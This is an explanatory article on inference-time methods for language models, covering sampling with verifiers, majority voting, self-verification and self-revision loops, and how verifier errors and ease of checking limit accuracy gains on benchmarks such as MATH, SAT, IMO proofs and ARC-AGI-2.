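Estimating availability from a model's average accuracy can overstate it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calculates that ten tries by Llama-3-8B-Instruct would include a right answer for 61% of the 128 problems in this set. In the same data, the model solved the average problem 27% of the time, which would imply 96% if all the problems were equally hard. The true figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of them. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that assuming equal difficulty never underestimates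 availability.

High availability also doesn't always mean that a model can solve the problem. Sixteen blind guesses at a four-option question include the right option 99% of the time. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the small model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Some of those right answers were presumably lucky, and a verifier that read the working would have good reason to reject them.

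### How a verifier's mistakes cap accuracy

Consider a verifier that accepts or rejects each candidate, and a wrapper that returns one of the accepted candidates at random. Let p be the chance that a candidate is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A candidate is both right and accepted with probability a = tp, and the verifier accepts it, right or wrong, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). Iyengar derives the exact accuracy with N samples:

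accuracy = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The ratio a/s is the share of accepted candidates that are right. It doesn't depend on N, so drawing more samples can't raise accuracy above a/s.

The table shows this calculation for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. The model answers the easier question correctly 20% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time.

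| Samples | Easier: right answer present | Easier: wrapper right | Harder: right answer present | Harder: wrapper right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 69% | 87% | 16% |
| Limit | 100% | 69% | 100% | 16% |

The verifier is equally good on both questions, but the harder one has 49 wrong candidates for every right one, so most of the candidates it accepts there are wrong.

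Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the same effect by adding errors to a perfect verifier. A 1-billion-parameter model answered each of 512 GSM8K questions 32 times. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and a vote was right 45.5% of the time. Selection with the perfect verifier reached 77.2%, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 32. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when Hou flipped 10% of the verdicts at random, and to 28.7%, well below the vote, when 30% were flipped. If all the questions had been equally hard, the formula would have given about 70% with 10% flipped, so the hard questions probably account for much of the drop to 53.1%.

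Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed the cap on real programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*). Their wrapper sampled programs until one passed a benchmark's original tests, and they then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. For several weak models, a program that passed was less likely to be right than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy however many samples the wrapper drew.

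They also found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even if computation was free. This is because models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so programs that pass only after many attempts come mostly from hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be a mistake. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics, using human experts to recheck the accepted answers.

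These papers use "false positive rate" in two ways, which can make their results seem contradictory. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models. Iyengar means the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which is higher for stronger models. On one programming benchmark, it was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. These findings can both be true. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. If every right program passes, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. A verifier's measured error rate therefore applies only to the model whose answers it judged.

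### More judges

Hou flipped verdicts at random, so calling the verifier again would have corrected many of them, but real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls raised the two acceptance rates to 96% and 53%, and changed the wrapper's accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

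The same procedure worked on GPQA. Judging with nine calls instead of one reduced the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 with 64. Extra judging raises the highest attainable accuracy only if it lowers the ratio of wrong acceptances to right ones, and it's hard to predict whether it will.

Ranking the candidates was no more dependable than accepting or rejecting them. Iyengar tested ranking by the score from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers. Returning the top-scoring candidate gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, worse than a single judge call.

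A verifier can also lower accuracy by rejecting correct answers when there are no others to replace them. In the same study, a software agent fixed 32.5% of a set of bugs with one attempt per bug, but only 25.1% when a model-based verifier filtered those attempts.

### The model as its own verifier

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) is probably the most ambitious test of a model judging its own answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each question 200 times, then checked each candidate answer up to 50 times. For each check, it rewrote the candidate as a theorem with lemmas and proofs before looking for errors. The wrapper averaged the verdicts to score each candidate. If the top candidates scored within 5% of each other and disagreed, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

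| Benchmark | Questions | One reply | Vote over 200 | Self-verification of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 (one exam) | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The vote used far fewer calls, but more votes would not have closed the gap. Voting over 1,000 replies was no better overall than voting over 200, and 10,000 votes gave the same accuracy on AIME as 50. On one AIME problem, the right answer, 601, appeared only once in 200 replies, while the wrong answer 1 appeared 124 times. Verification gave the single right solution an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.36 for the answer 1 and 0.76 for the highest-scoring wrong answer.

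This also shows how ranking can exceed the limit on accept-or-reject selection. A verifier that accepted every solution scoring above 0.5 would have let through 25 wrong solutions along with the right one. When the wrapper takes only the top-scoring candidate, its accuracy depends on how often the highest-scoring candidates are right. Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions with at least one right candidate, accuracy rose with the number of samples. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right solution that is also well written, and so easier to verify.

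Each AIME question cost about $650 at the rates of the time. Discarding weak candidates early cut this to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier cut it to $12. Each result comes from a single run, and the AIME gain over voting is four problems.

Much of the benefit came from comparing candidates. Without the pairwise step, self-verification got 457 MATH questions right, fewer than the vote. Models often miss an error when given one solution alone, and a disagreement between two solutions helps locate it. In a programming example from *V1* (2026), a model that graded candidates one at a time gave 12 of 16 the top mark, and the wrapper returned a program that was too slow for large inputs. Comparing the candidates in pairs worked better.

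Simpler self-verification has a weaker record. In Mirzaei's test, using a single call to judge eight solutions did worse than voting. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues applied a plain model judge to the outputs of four multi-agent systems built on small models. On average, the judge was less accurate than voting for three systems and 0.1 points more accurate for the fourth. Their own method, which judges only the steps where the solutions diverge, beat voting by about 3 points on average, but its judge had extra training for the task. *RVG-Bench* (2026), which asks models to find moments in videos, reports that self-verification looks promising for capable proprietary models but does not reliably help open ones.

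*PoTRE* (2026) reports that a model that read all the candidate solutions recovered 22% to 41% of right answers that had lost the vote. The test included only cases the vote had got wrong, so the method couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the figure doesn't show whether it raises accuracy overall. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out that a stronger model used as the verifier may solve the question itself and pick the matching candidate. The gain is then real, but the user could perhaps have got it by asking the stronger model directly.

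### When to override the vote

Ma and Zhang ran three open reasoning models (DeepSeek's R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B) on 150 problems from five mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. The baseline was a vote over 16 answers.

Across the three models, the vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right 87.7% of the time. The 9.3-point difference, which *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) calls the oracle gap, is the most that any method of choosing among those answers could gain over the vote. When the vote was wrong, a right answer was present only 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%), so even a perfect verifier could not have corrected the other 57% of wrong votes.

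Attempts to close the gap by selecting among candidate answers had mixed results. In an earlier version of the experiment, each model judged its five most frequent answers four times. Overriding the vote only when the verdicts were unanimous raised accuracy by 0.1 points. Using the larger gpt-oss-120b to choose among R1-8B's candidates raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the test problems but lowered it by 1.1 points on the development problems.

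The main experiment therefore tested three methods that produce new answers. Each method made eight more attempts at a problem, and the wrapper overrode the vote only if at least a set number of the eight agreed on a different answer. In the first method, the same model reasoned through the problem again. In the second, it wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and an ordinary computer ran them. In the third, a different model, called the helper, made the eight attempts. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

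| Source of the eight attempts | 5 must agree | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Helper more accurate than the base model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Helper less accurate than the base model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model almost never changed the vote. When the vote was wrong and five new attempts had to agree, they failed to agree on any answer 60% of the time, supported the wrong answer 31% of the time, and overrode it less than 5% of the time. Concentrated errors would produce this result, since the new attempts come from the same distribution as the old ones.

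Programs overrode 20% of the wrong votes at the same setting and supported only 11% of them. When five programs had to agree, they produced 2.81 rescues per 100 cases, about four times the number of regressions. Requiring six or more produced rescues and no regressions. More reasoning used the same number of extra calls, so the number of calls doesn't explain the advantage. Running the code seems to matter too. When gpt-oss-20b predicted its programs' outputs instead of having them run, it overrode no votes on the test problems at the reported threshold. Running the same programs gained 3.3 points, though the overrides came from only five problems.

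Many programs failed to produce a usable answer, which was their main weakness. Programs suit contest mathematics unusually well because a search over small cases can often find the answer, so the result may not carry over to questions that are hard to turn into code.

More accurate helpers gave the largest gains, with 9.04 rescues per 100 cases when five had to agree. But a user with access to a stronger model could use it alone, and no pairing was clearly more accurate than that. R1-8B scored 69.6% alone and about 83.6% with Qwen3-30B as its helper. A vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B answers scored 84.0%, so R1-8B's 16 answers added computation but no accuracy. With the same helper, gpt-oss-20b scored 2.0 points above the helper's eight answers alone, with an interval from −0.4 to 4.7.

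Requiring more agreement made overrides rarer, but not always more reliable. For the more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven had to agree, but 54% were when all eight had to. The unanimous overrides came from only five distinct problems, and those by programs came from eight, so the lack of regressions at the strictest settings is weak evidence that programs are safe. Ma and Zhang also examined some of the thresholds after seeing test results.

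### Searching for an answer the model accepts

Sampling leaves many questions without a right candidate. If a task has a fixed list of possible answers, a wrapper can build the candidates itself. *P(Yes)* (Stambler, 2026) does this for tasks with several blanks that depend on each other, such as seating four guests according to a list of clues. Every combination of options is a possible candidate, so a right answer is always available in principle. The wrapper can still fail if the search never reaches the right answer or the model gives a wrong answer a higher score.

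To score a candidate, the wrapper fills in all the blanks, then prompts the model with the task, the completed answer and a question about whether every blank is correct. The model writes no reasoning, and the score is its probability of "Yes". For a general-purpose model such as Qwen, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The method therefore needs an interface that returns probabilities, but not the model's weights.

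The search then looks for candidates with higher scores:

1. The wrapper ranks the options for each blank, scores a shortlist of about 16 complete answers, and keeps the best.
2. It changes one blank at a time and records how much each change raises or lowers the score.
3. It changes pairs of blanks together, using the two most promising options for each, and records how far the effect differs from the sum of the two separate changes.
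4. An algorithm called belief propagation combines these measurements into a proposal that may change many blanks at once. This step is ordinary arithmetic and needs no model calls.
5. The model scores the proposal, and the wrapper keeps the highest-scoring answer so far.

The pairs matter because some errors can't be fixed one blank at a time. In one puzzle, the starting answer put Ana and Dev in seat 2 and Ben in seat 1, and scored 0.14. Moving only Dev to seat 1 creates a clash with Ben, and moving only Ben to seat 4 leaves Ana and Dev both in seat 2. Making both moves solves the puzzle and scores 0.80. The search found this solution after scoring 37 answers.

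On 128 logic puzzles, the search raised the number that Qwen3.8-27B got completely right from 2 to 30, and the share of individual blanks it got right from 27.8% to 48.5%. It used about 217 evaluations per puzzle, where one evaluation means scoring one complete answer. This run followed the steps above, with random changes to one or two blanks. A run with random changes to single blanks alone had no new changes left to try after about 43 evaluations and got 8 puzzles right. The increase from 2 to 30 is fifteenfold largely because so few puzzles were right at the start, and 98 of the 128 were still wrong after the search.

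To find out why, Stambler scored every possible answer to the 51 puzzles that had at most 2,048 possible answers. The highest-scoring answer was right for 21 puzzles (41.2%). On the other 30, even a perfect search would have returned a wrong answer, because a wrong answer had the highest score. The starting answers were right on only 2 of the 51, so better search could raise accuracy considerably before reaching the 41.2% limit.

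On a set of 68 short forms there was much less to gain. The starting answers were right on 31 forms, and a search that always found the highest-scoring answer would have been right on 33. The actual search was right on 34. The difference is tiny, but it shows that finding a higher-scoring answer can mean replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

The method also worked on models trained to return a probability for each option, including JEV, which Stambler could reach only through an API. On 47 of the puzzles, the search raised JEV's score from 9 correct to an average of 31.7 over three runs, even though the API rounds probabilities to two decimals, which produces many ties. It raised StartLux Instant's score from 10 to 35, taking about 13 seconds per puzzle. A version of StartLux that reasons before it answers got 25 right without the search and took about 26 seconds per puzzle. This suggests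 that search can compete with a reasoning mode on such puzzles, though the reasoning version was run only once.

The puzzles have exact rules, and their generator checked by brute force that each had only one solution, so a short program could solve all 128 without a language model. The method would be more useful on tasks whose rules are hard to write down. The forms are closer to that kind of task, but on examples not used to develop the method, its gain was smallest on the forms.

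## Asking the model to revise its own answer

A revision wrapper shows the model its earlier answer and asks for a better one, so unlike a vote, it can reach an answer that no sample contained. But it normally returns the last version even if it is no better, so it can also discard a right answer.

Two protocols are common. In the two-step protocol, one call answers the question, and a second call receives the question and answer and either keeps or changes the answer. In the three-step protocol, one call answers the question, a second critiques the answer by listing its problems, and a third rewrites the answer using that list. Each further round repeats the critique and the rewrite, so one round takes three calls and two rounds take five.

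In a word problem given to GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 people, and bags cost $2 each. The model removed the absent quarter, leaving 12 guests, and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, which gave 9 bags and a total of $18. When the next prompt asked it to find problems with this answer, it identified the mistake and corrected the total to $24.

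In what researchers call intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without outside information. Outside feedback, such as a failed software test or a list of broken logical rules, makes revision easier because it gives the model new information about the answer.

### Self-Refine and the case against it

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has the model alternate between critiquing and rewriting its answer up to four times. Each rewriting prompt includes all the earlier drafts and critiques to help the model avoid repeating a mistake. The process can stop early if the model finds nothing to fix. The prompts also contain examples of good feedback, which names a specific fault and a specific remedy, such as replacing a slow loop in a program with a formula.

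"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" tested self-revision with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks. The gains were large on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. In a dialogue task, GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first replies. On grade-school mathematics, however, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT's from 74.8% to 75.0%, while GPT-3.5's did not improve. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics answers, although about a quarter of them were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

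Huang and colleagues argued that other published gains depended on the same kind of help. In the experiments on two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, the researchers used the right answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never had a chance to change an answer that was already right. The table shows percentage accuracy with and without this help. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

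| Model and benchmark | One call | Up to two rounds, stopping at the right answer | Two rounds without help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Random guessing would explain most of the largest gain. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If a wrapper replaces only wrong answers, each time picking at random from the options it hasn't tried, it corrects on average a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second, or half in total. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning.

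The wording of the critique prompt affected how much accuracy fell. One round of revision lowered Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt and to 58.0% with another. But none of the three prompts that Huang and colleagues tried on Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo raised either model's accuracy on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA.

Huang and colleagues objected to Self-Refine's first prompt. One task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly require all of them. The critique prompt then asked for the missing ones. In the original experiment, ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts rose from 44.0% to 67.0% over seven calls. When they put the full instruction in the first prompt, coverage reached 81.8% in a single call, and adding the Self-Refine loop lowered it to 75.1%. In Mirzaei's later comparison, Self-Refine scored below voting at the same token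 count, which adds to the doubts about its value for reasoning.

Recent work suggests that small models have trouble correcting errors as well as finding them. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their wrong solutions with the right answers, and asked them to write hints that didn't reveal the answers. The models then retried the questions using their own hints. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though the models retried only questions they had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall. Longer hints went with smaller gains, and many of the longer ones were repetitive or continued the problem text. A model's explanation of a mistake after seeing the answer is also weak evidence that it could have avoided the mistake. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three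 short texts to their authors' ages. After learning the true ages, one model blamed its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six.

### Where a second look helps

By 2026 there was evidence that intrinsic self-correction can work on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on six benchmarks at temperature 0, without ever telling the models whether an answer was right. They used the two-step protocol for logic formulas and three word games, and the three-step protocol for BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and for multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge.

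The logic formulas were Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. The model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. For example, the clause "x1 or x15 or not x19" holds if x1 is true, x15 is true or x19 is false. One problem has 19 variables and 40 clauses. It has 524,288 possible assignments, but checking one means reading just 40 short clauses.

The table compares SAT with the multiple-choice part of BBEH. Rescues and regressions are percentages of all questions.

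| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT rescues / regressions | BBEH choice accuracy | BBEH choice rescues / regressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 32.5 / 2.1 | 27.75 → 26.5 | 8.5 / 9.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 17.9 / 0 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 12.75 / 13.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 39.0 → 42.75 | 7.0 / 3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 22.6 / 0.4 | 42.0 → 47.75 | 15.5 / 9.75 |
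| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.0 / 0 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 4.0 / 2.9 |

All five SAT gains were statistically significant, and regressions were rare. On the multiple-choice tasks, two models got slightly worse, and only DeepSeek and Flash Lite improved significantly.

A regression rate measured over all questions can look small when the model had few right answers to lose. Haiku's 13.25% regression rate on BBEH means it lost 38% of the answers it had right. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku started with 11.0% right and lost about three quarters of those, but it gained slightly more right answers than it lost and finished at 13.5%. Since it lost most of its original right answers, revision there seems to have worked more like answering again than correcting. Four of the five models started between 9.5% and 16.5% on these questions, which is probably no better than guessing.

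Haiku also did worse after revising its answers in Codenames, a game in which the model sees six words and must give a one-word clue that points a guesser to three of them. Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89 out of 3. Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved from 1.20 to 1.29, so replacing most clues is not always harmful. But a wrapper that changes almost every answer isn't selecting the weak ones, and users can measure how often it changes answers without knowing the right ones.

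Some of the score differences in the word games are noise. For example, Mistral's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003, but the revision step changed 0.0% of its guesses, so almost all of the drop must come from variation between runs.

### Why ease of checking matters

The identity from the section on measurement, which weighs repaired errors against spoiled right answers, shows how SAT differs from multiple choice. Mistral began with 34.6% of the SAT problems right. Revision repaired 49.7% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.1% of the right ones:

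0.654 × 0.497 − 0.346 × 0.061 = 0.304, a gain of 30.4 points.

Haiku began BBEH multiple choice with almost the same accuracy, 35.0%. Revision repaired 19.6% of the wrong answers and spoiled 37.9% of the right ones:

0.650 × 0.196 − 0.350 × 0.379 = −0.005, a loss of half a point.

When an answer is easy to check, the model is more likely to keep it if it is correct and fix it if it is wrong. In a satisfiability problem, for example, finding that an assignment satisfies every clause gives a clear reason to keep it. If the assignment fails, the check shows which clause is unsatisfied and therefore which variables might need to change. A multiple-choice question about everyday judgement has no comparable check. The model can only compare the options again, and a prompt that invites criticism may push it towards a different one.

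Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern among the 23 tasks in BBEH. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each task from 1 to 100 for how easily its answers could be verified and how much reasoning it required. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with reasoning. Revision gained 13.4 points on a task about who is lying and 12.7 on arithmetic with dates and times. It lost 4.3 points on film recommendations and 3.4 on detecting sarcasm, two tasks that scored low on both scales.

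The relation was not consistent across tasks and models. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. The judges gave these puzzles only 36 for ease of verification but 97 for reasoning. The correlation with ease of verification was significant for only three of the five models.

The BBEH prompts may explain part of the result. The first prompt asked for only a short string or an option letter, while the final one told the model it could think step by step. A model that reasoned only in the last call would improve most on tasks that need reasoning, even if it never corrected anything. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt added no new facts about the task, but the prompts still differed in whether they invited reasoning. The SAT result is more convincing because the prompts for SAT and Humanity's Last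 Exam asked for analysis or reasoning from the start.

The wrapper is also unnecessary for SAT, because an ordinary program can check an assignment instantly and, for formulas of this size, can find a satisfying one. It is unclear whether the benefit extends to tasks where a model can check an answer but a program can't, which is where it would be of practical use. The study didn't compare revision with voting or a second independent attempt, so it doesn't show that revision is the best use of the extra calls.

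### Whether stronger models correct fewer of their errors

A strong model has fewer errors to repair, so its gain is usually smaller. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) also claims that a stronger model repairs a smaller share of its errors. Li collected wrong answers from three older models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked each model to check and correct its own. DeepSeek-Chat (94.0% accurate) corrected 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 (66.4% accurate) and 29.1% for Claude 3 Haiku (70.4% accurate). Li's explanation is that strong models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak models make more arithmetic slips, which they can catch by rechecking.

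DeepSeek made only 30 errors, however, and corrected five, so the 95% interval for its correction rate is wide (6% to 35%) and includes both of the other models' rates. The difference was clearer when Li allowed up to three rounds. DeepSeek then corrected 20% of its errors, Haiku 61% and GPT-3.5 68%, but these are the best rates reached in any round. Because the experiment started only from wrong answers, a model that changed its answer every time would score well and could still replace many right answers with wrong ones in use.

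Li also reports that all three models corrected their errors less often when told where they had thought the error was. But in the paper's own results, DeepSeek's correction rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7% with these hints. The samples are again too small to provide much evidence either way. Li assigned the error types using the models' own descriptions of their mistakes, so the "depth" explanation is also hard to assess.

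The counts that Stav and colleagues published allow a test on newer models. The table uses them to show the share of each model's wrong answers that revision corrected. Before revision, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on the first three tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate on the fourth.

| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
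| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT | 50% | 74% | 68% | 58% | 100% |
| BBEH, short answers | 15% | 14% | 22% | 24% | 9% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 12% | 20% | 11% | 27% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 12% | 17% | 19% | 16% |

Li's pattern appears only for the short answers in BBEH. On SAT the order is nearly reversed, although Gemini's 100% is based on only seven errors. The other two tests show no clear trend. Lee cites the claim as an established finding, but this evidence doesn't support it as a general rule.

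Gemini changed the smallest share of its right answers to wrong ones on both benchmarks. On BBEH multiple choice it spoiled 3.5% of them, compared with 8% to 38% for the other models. On Humanity's Last Exam it spoiled 27%, compared with 52% to 77% for the others. A stronger model may be better at leaving right answers alone, which matters more when more of its initial answers are right.

### Proofs that must pass five checks

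A much longer revision loop produced strong results on competition mathematics in 2025. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, applied it to the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. They ran it separately with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In each case the same model wrote and checked the proofs, without web search, code or other tools. The loop works as follows:

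1. The model writes a proof. The prompt asks for rigour and tells it to report a partial result if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews and improves its work.
3. A verifier prompt asks the model to check every step and write a bug report, without fixing anything. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the bug report and removes false complaints.
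5. The model revises the proof using the report, and the wrapper returns to step 3.
6. The wrapper accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. It rejects a proof if critical errors or major gaps persist.

If a run fails, the wrapper can start again from the beginning.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. The baselines came from MathArena, which tests models on new mathematics competitions. For each problem, a model wrote 32 solutions and selected one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang report 85.7% accuracy for the pipeline, although five of six is 83.3%. The higher figure would match 36 of the 42 available marks, with full marks on five problems and one mark on the unsolved problem.

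In their first experiments with Gemini, Huang and Yang suggested induction in the prompt for Problem 1 and analytic geometry in the prompt for Problem 2. They later obtained solutions to both without hints, but this took more computation. None of the models solved Problem 6. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about where a tile could lie.

Results from a university competition are stronger evidence, because the contest took place after the code was public and MathArena ran the tests independently. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the pipeline. Those scores would have ranked 92nd and 3rd among the 434 human contestants.

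The five checks are a much stricter test than the critique in Self-Refine, which passed nearly everything. Suppose that 20% of proofs are right and that the verifier accepts 90% of right proofs and 30% of wrong ones. After one check, only 43% of the accepted proofs are right. If the five checks made independent mistakes, 59% of right proofs would pass all five, but only 0.2% of wrong ones would, so 98% of the accepted proofs would be right. The loop can still succeed after rejecting many right proofs, because it can revise them or start again.

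The true benefit is smaller than this calculation suggests, because checks by one model are not independent, and Iyengar's judges often accepted the same wrong answers. Huang and Yang say that their verifier seldom misses critical errors and that running it again usually catches the ones it missed, but they base this on experience rather than measured error rates.

Later systems use related designs, though not all of them are training-free. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, which uses Gemini Deep Think as a generator, a verifier and a reviser, and has moved from Olympiad problems to research mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2 instead trained its generator, its verifier and another model that checks the verifier. Nomos, which used a model with additional training, generated proofs in parallel, scored them and consolidated them. It achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam competition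 for university students without revising proofs in response to feedback.

### Programs tested on worked examples

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A wrapper can use the example pairs to check the model's work mechanically. It asks the model for a program that carries out the rule, runs the program on the examples, and returns any failures to the model for another attempt. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, describes this cycle as a refinement loop. The feedback comes partly from outside the model, so this is not intrinsic self-correction.

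Poetiq built a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize verified that it raised the score from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31 per task, a gain of 23 points for about 38 times the cost. Poetiq reports that a version built on Claude Opus 4.5 reached similar accuracy for about $60 per task. ARC Prize measured 37.6% at $2.20 per task for Opus alone. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that a version using an open GPT-OSS model gave strong results for less than one cent per problem.

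The same approach still worked when the model changed. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq's system scored 75% with GPT-5.2, without adjustments for that model. This was Poetiq's own result, not one from ARC Prize's official test, so it isn't directly comparable with the 54%.

Models without such loops soon passed Poetiq's 2025 score. IntuitionLabs, a secondary source, lists 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. It also lists scores for newer systems built around models, including 95.1% for Imbue's and 97.9% for Confluence Lab's. Loops therefore still seemed to add accuracy in 2026, but scores had much less room to rise.

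A program can reproduce a few example grids and still apply the wrong rule to the new one. ARC Prize also found signs that models had learned the benchmark's format. Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. That familiarity could raise the scores of both the plain model and the loop. ARC Prize adds that the loops it has seen are specific to one kind of task, and that a general version would still need some source of feedback.

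### Strict tests or more computation

The successful loops had stricter tests than the failed ones, but they also used far more computation. More calls alone are not enough to improve accuracy. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% with one call to 91.5% with three and 89.0% with five. Every round gave the model another chance to change a right answer, and it had no reliable test for whether the change was correct.

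Unlike those problems, Olympiad proofs often need more reasoning than fits in one call. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all on the first draft. They designed step 2 partly to give the model another 32,768. Some of their gain may therefore come from finishing incomplete proofs rather than correcting mistaken ones. Extra rounds can't help with grade-school problems in this way, because those fit easily into a single call.

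The Olympiad comparison didn't match budgets either. An accepted proof takes at least seven calls (one to draft, one to improve and five to check), and revisions and restarts add more. The baseline generated 32 full solutions and used further calls to choose among them, but it had a fixed limit, while Huang and Yang ran their procedure as many times as they needed. On ARC-AGI-2, $31 would pay for about 38 plain attempts by Gemini 3 Pro, but the published comparison is with only one.

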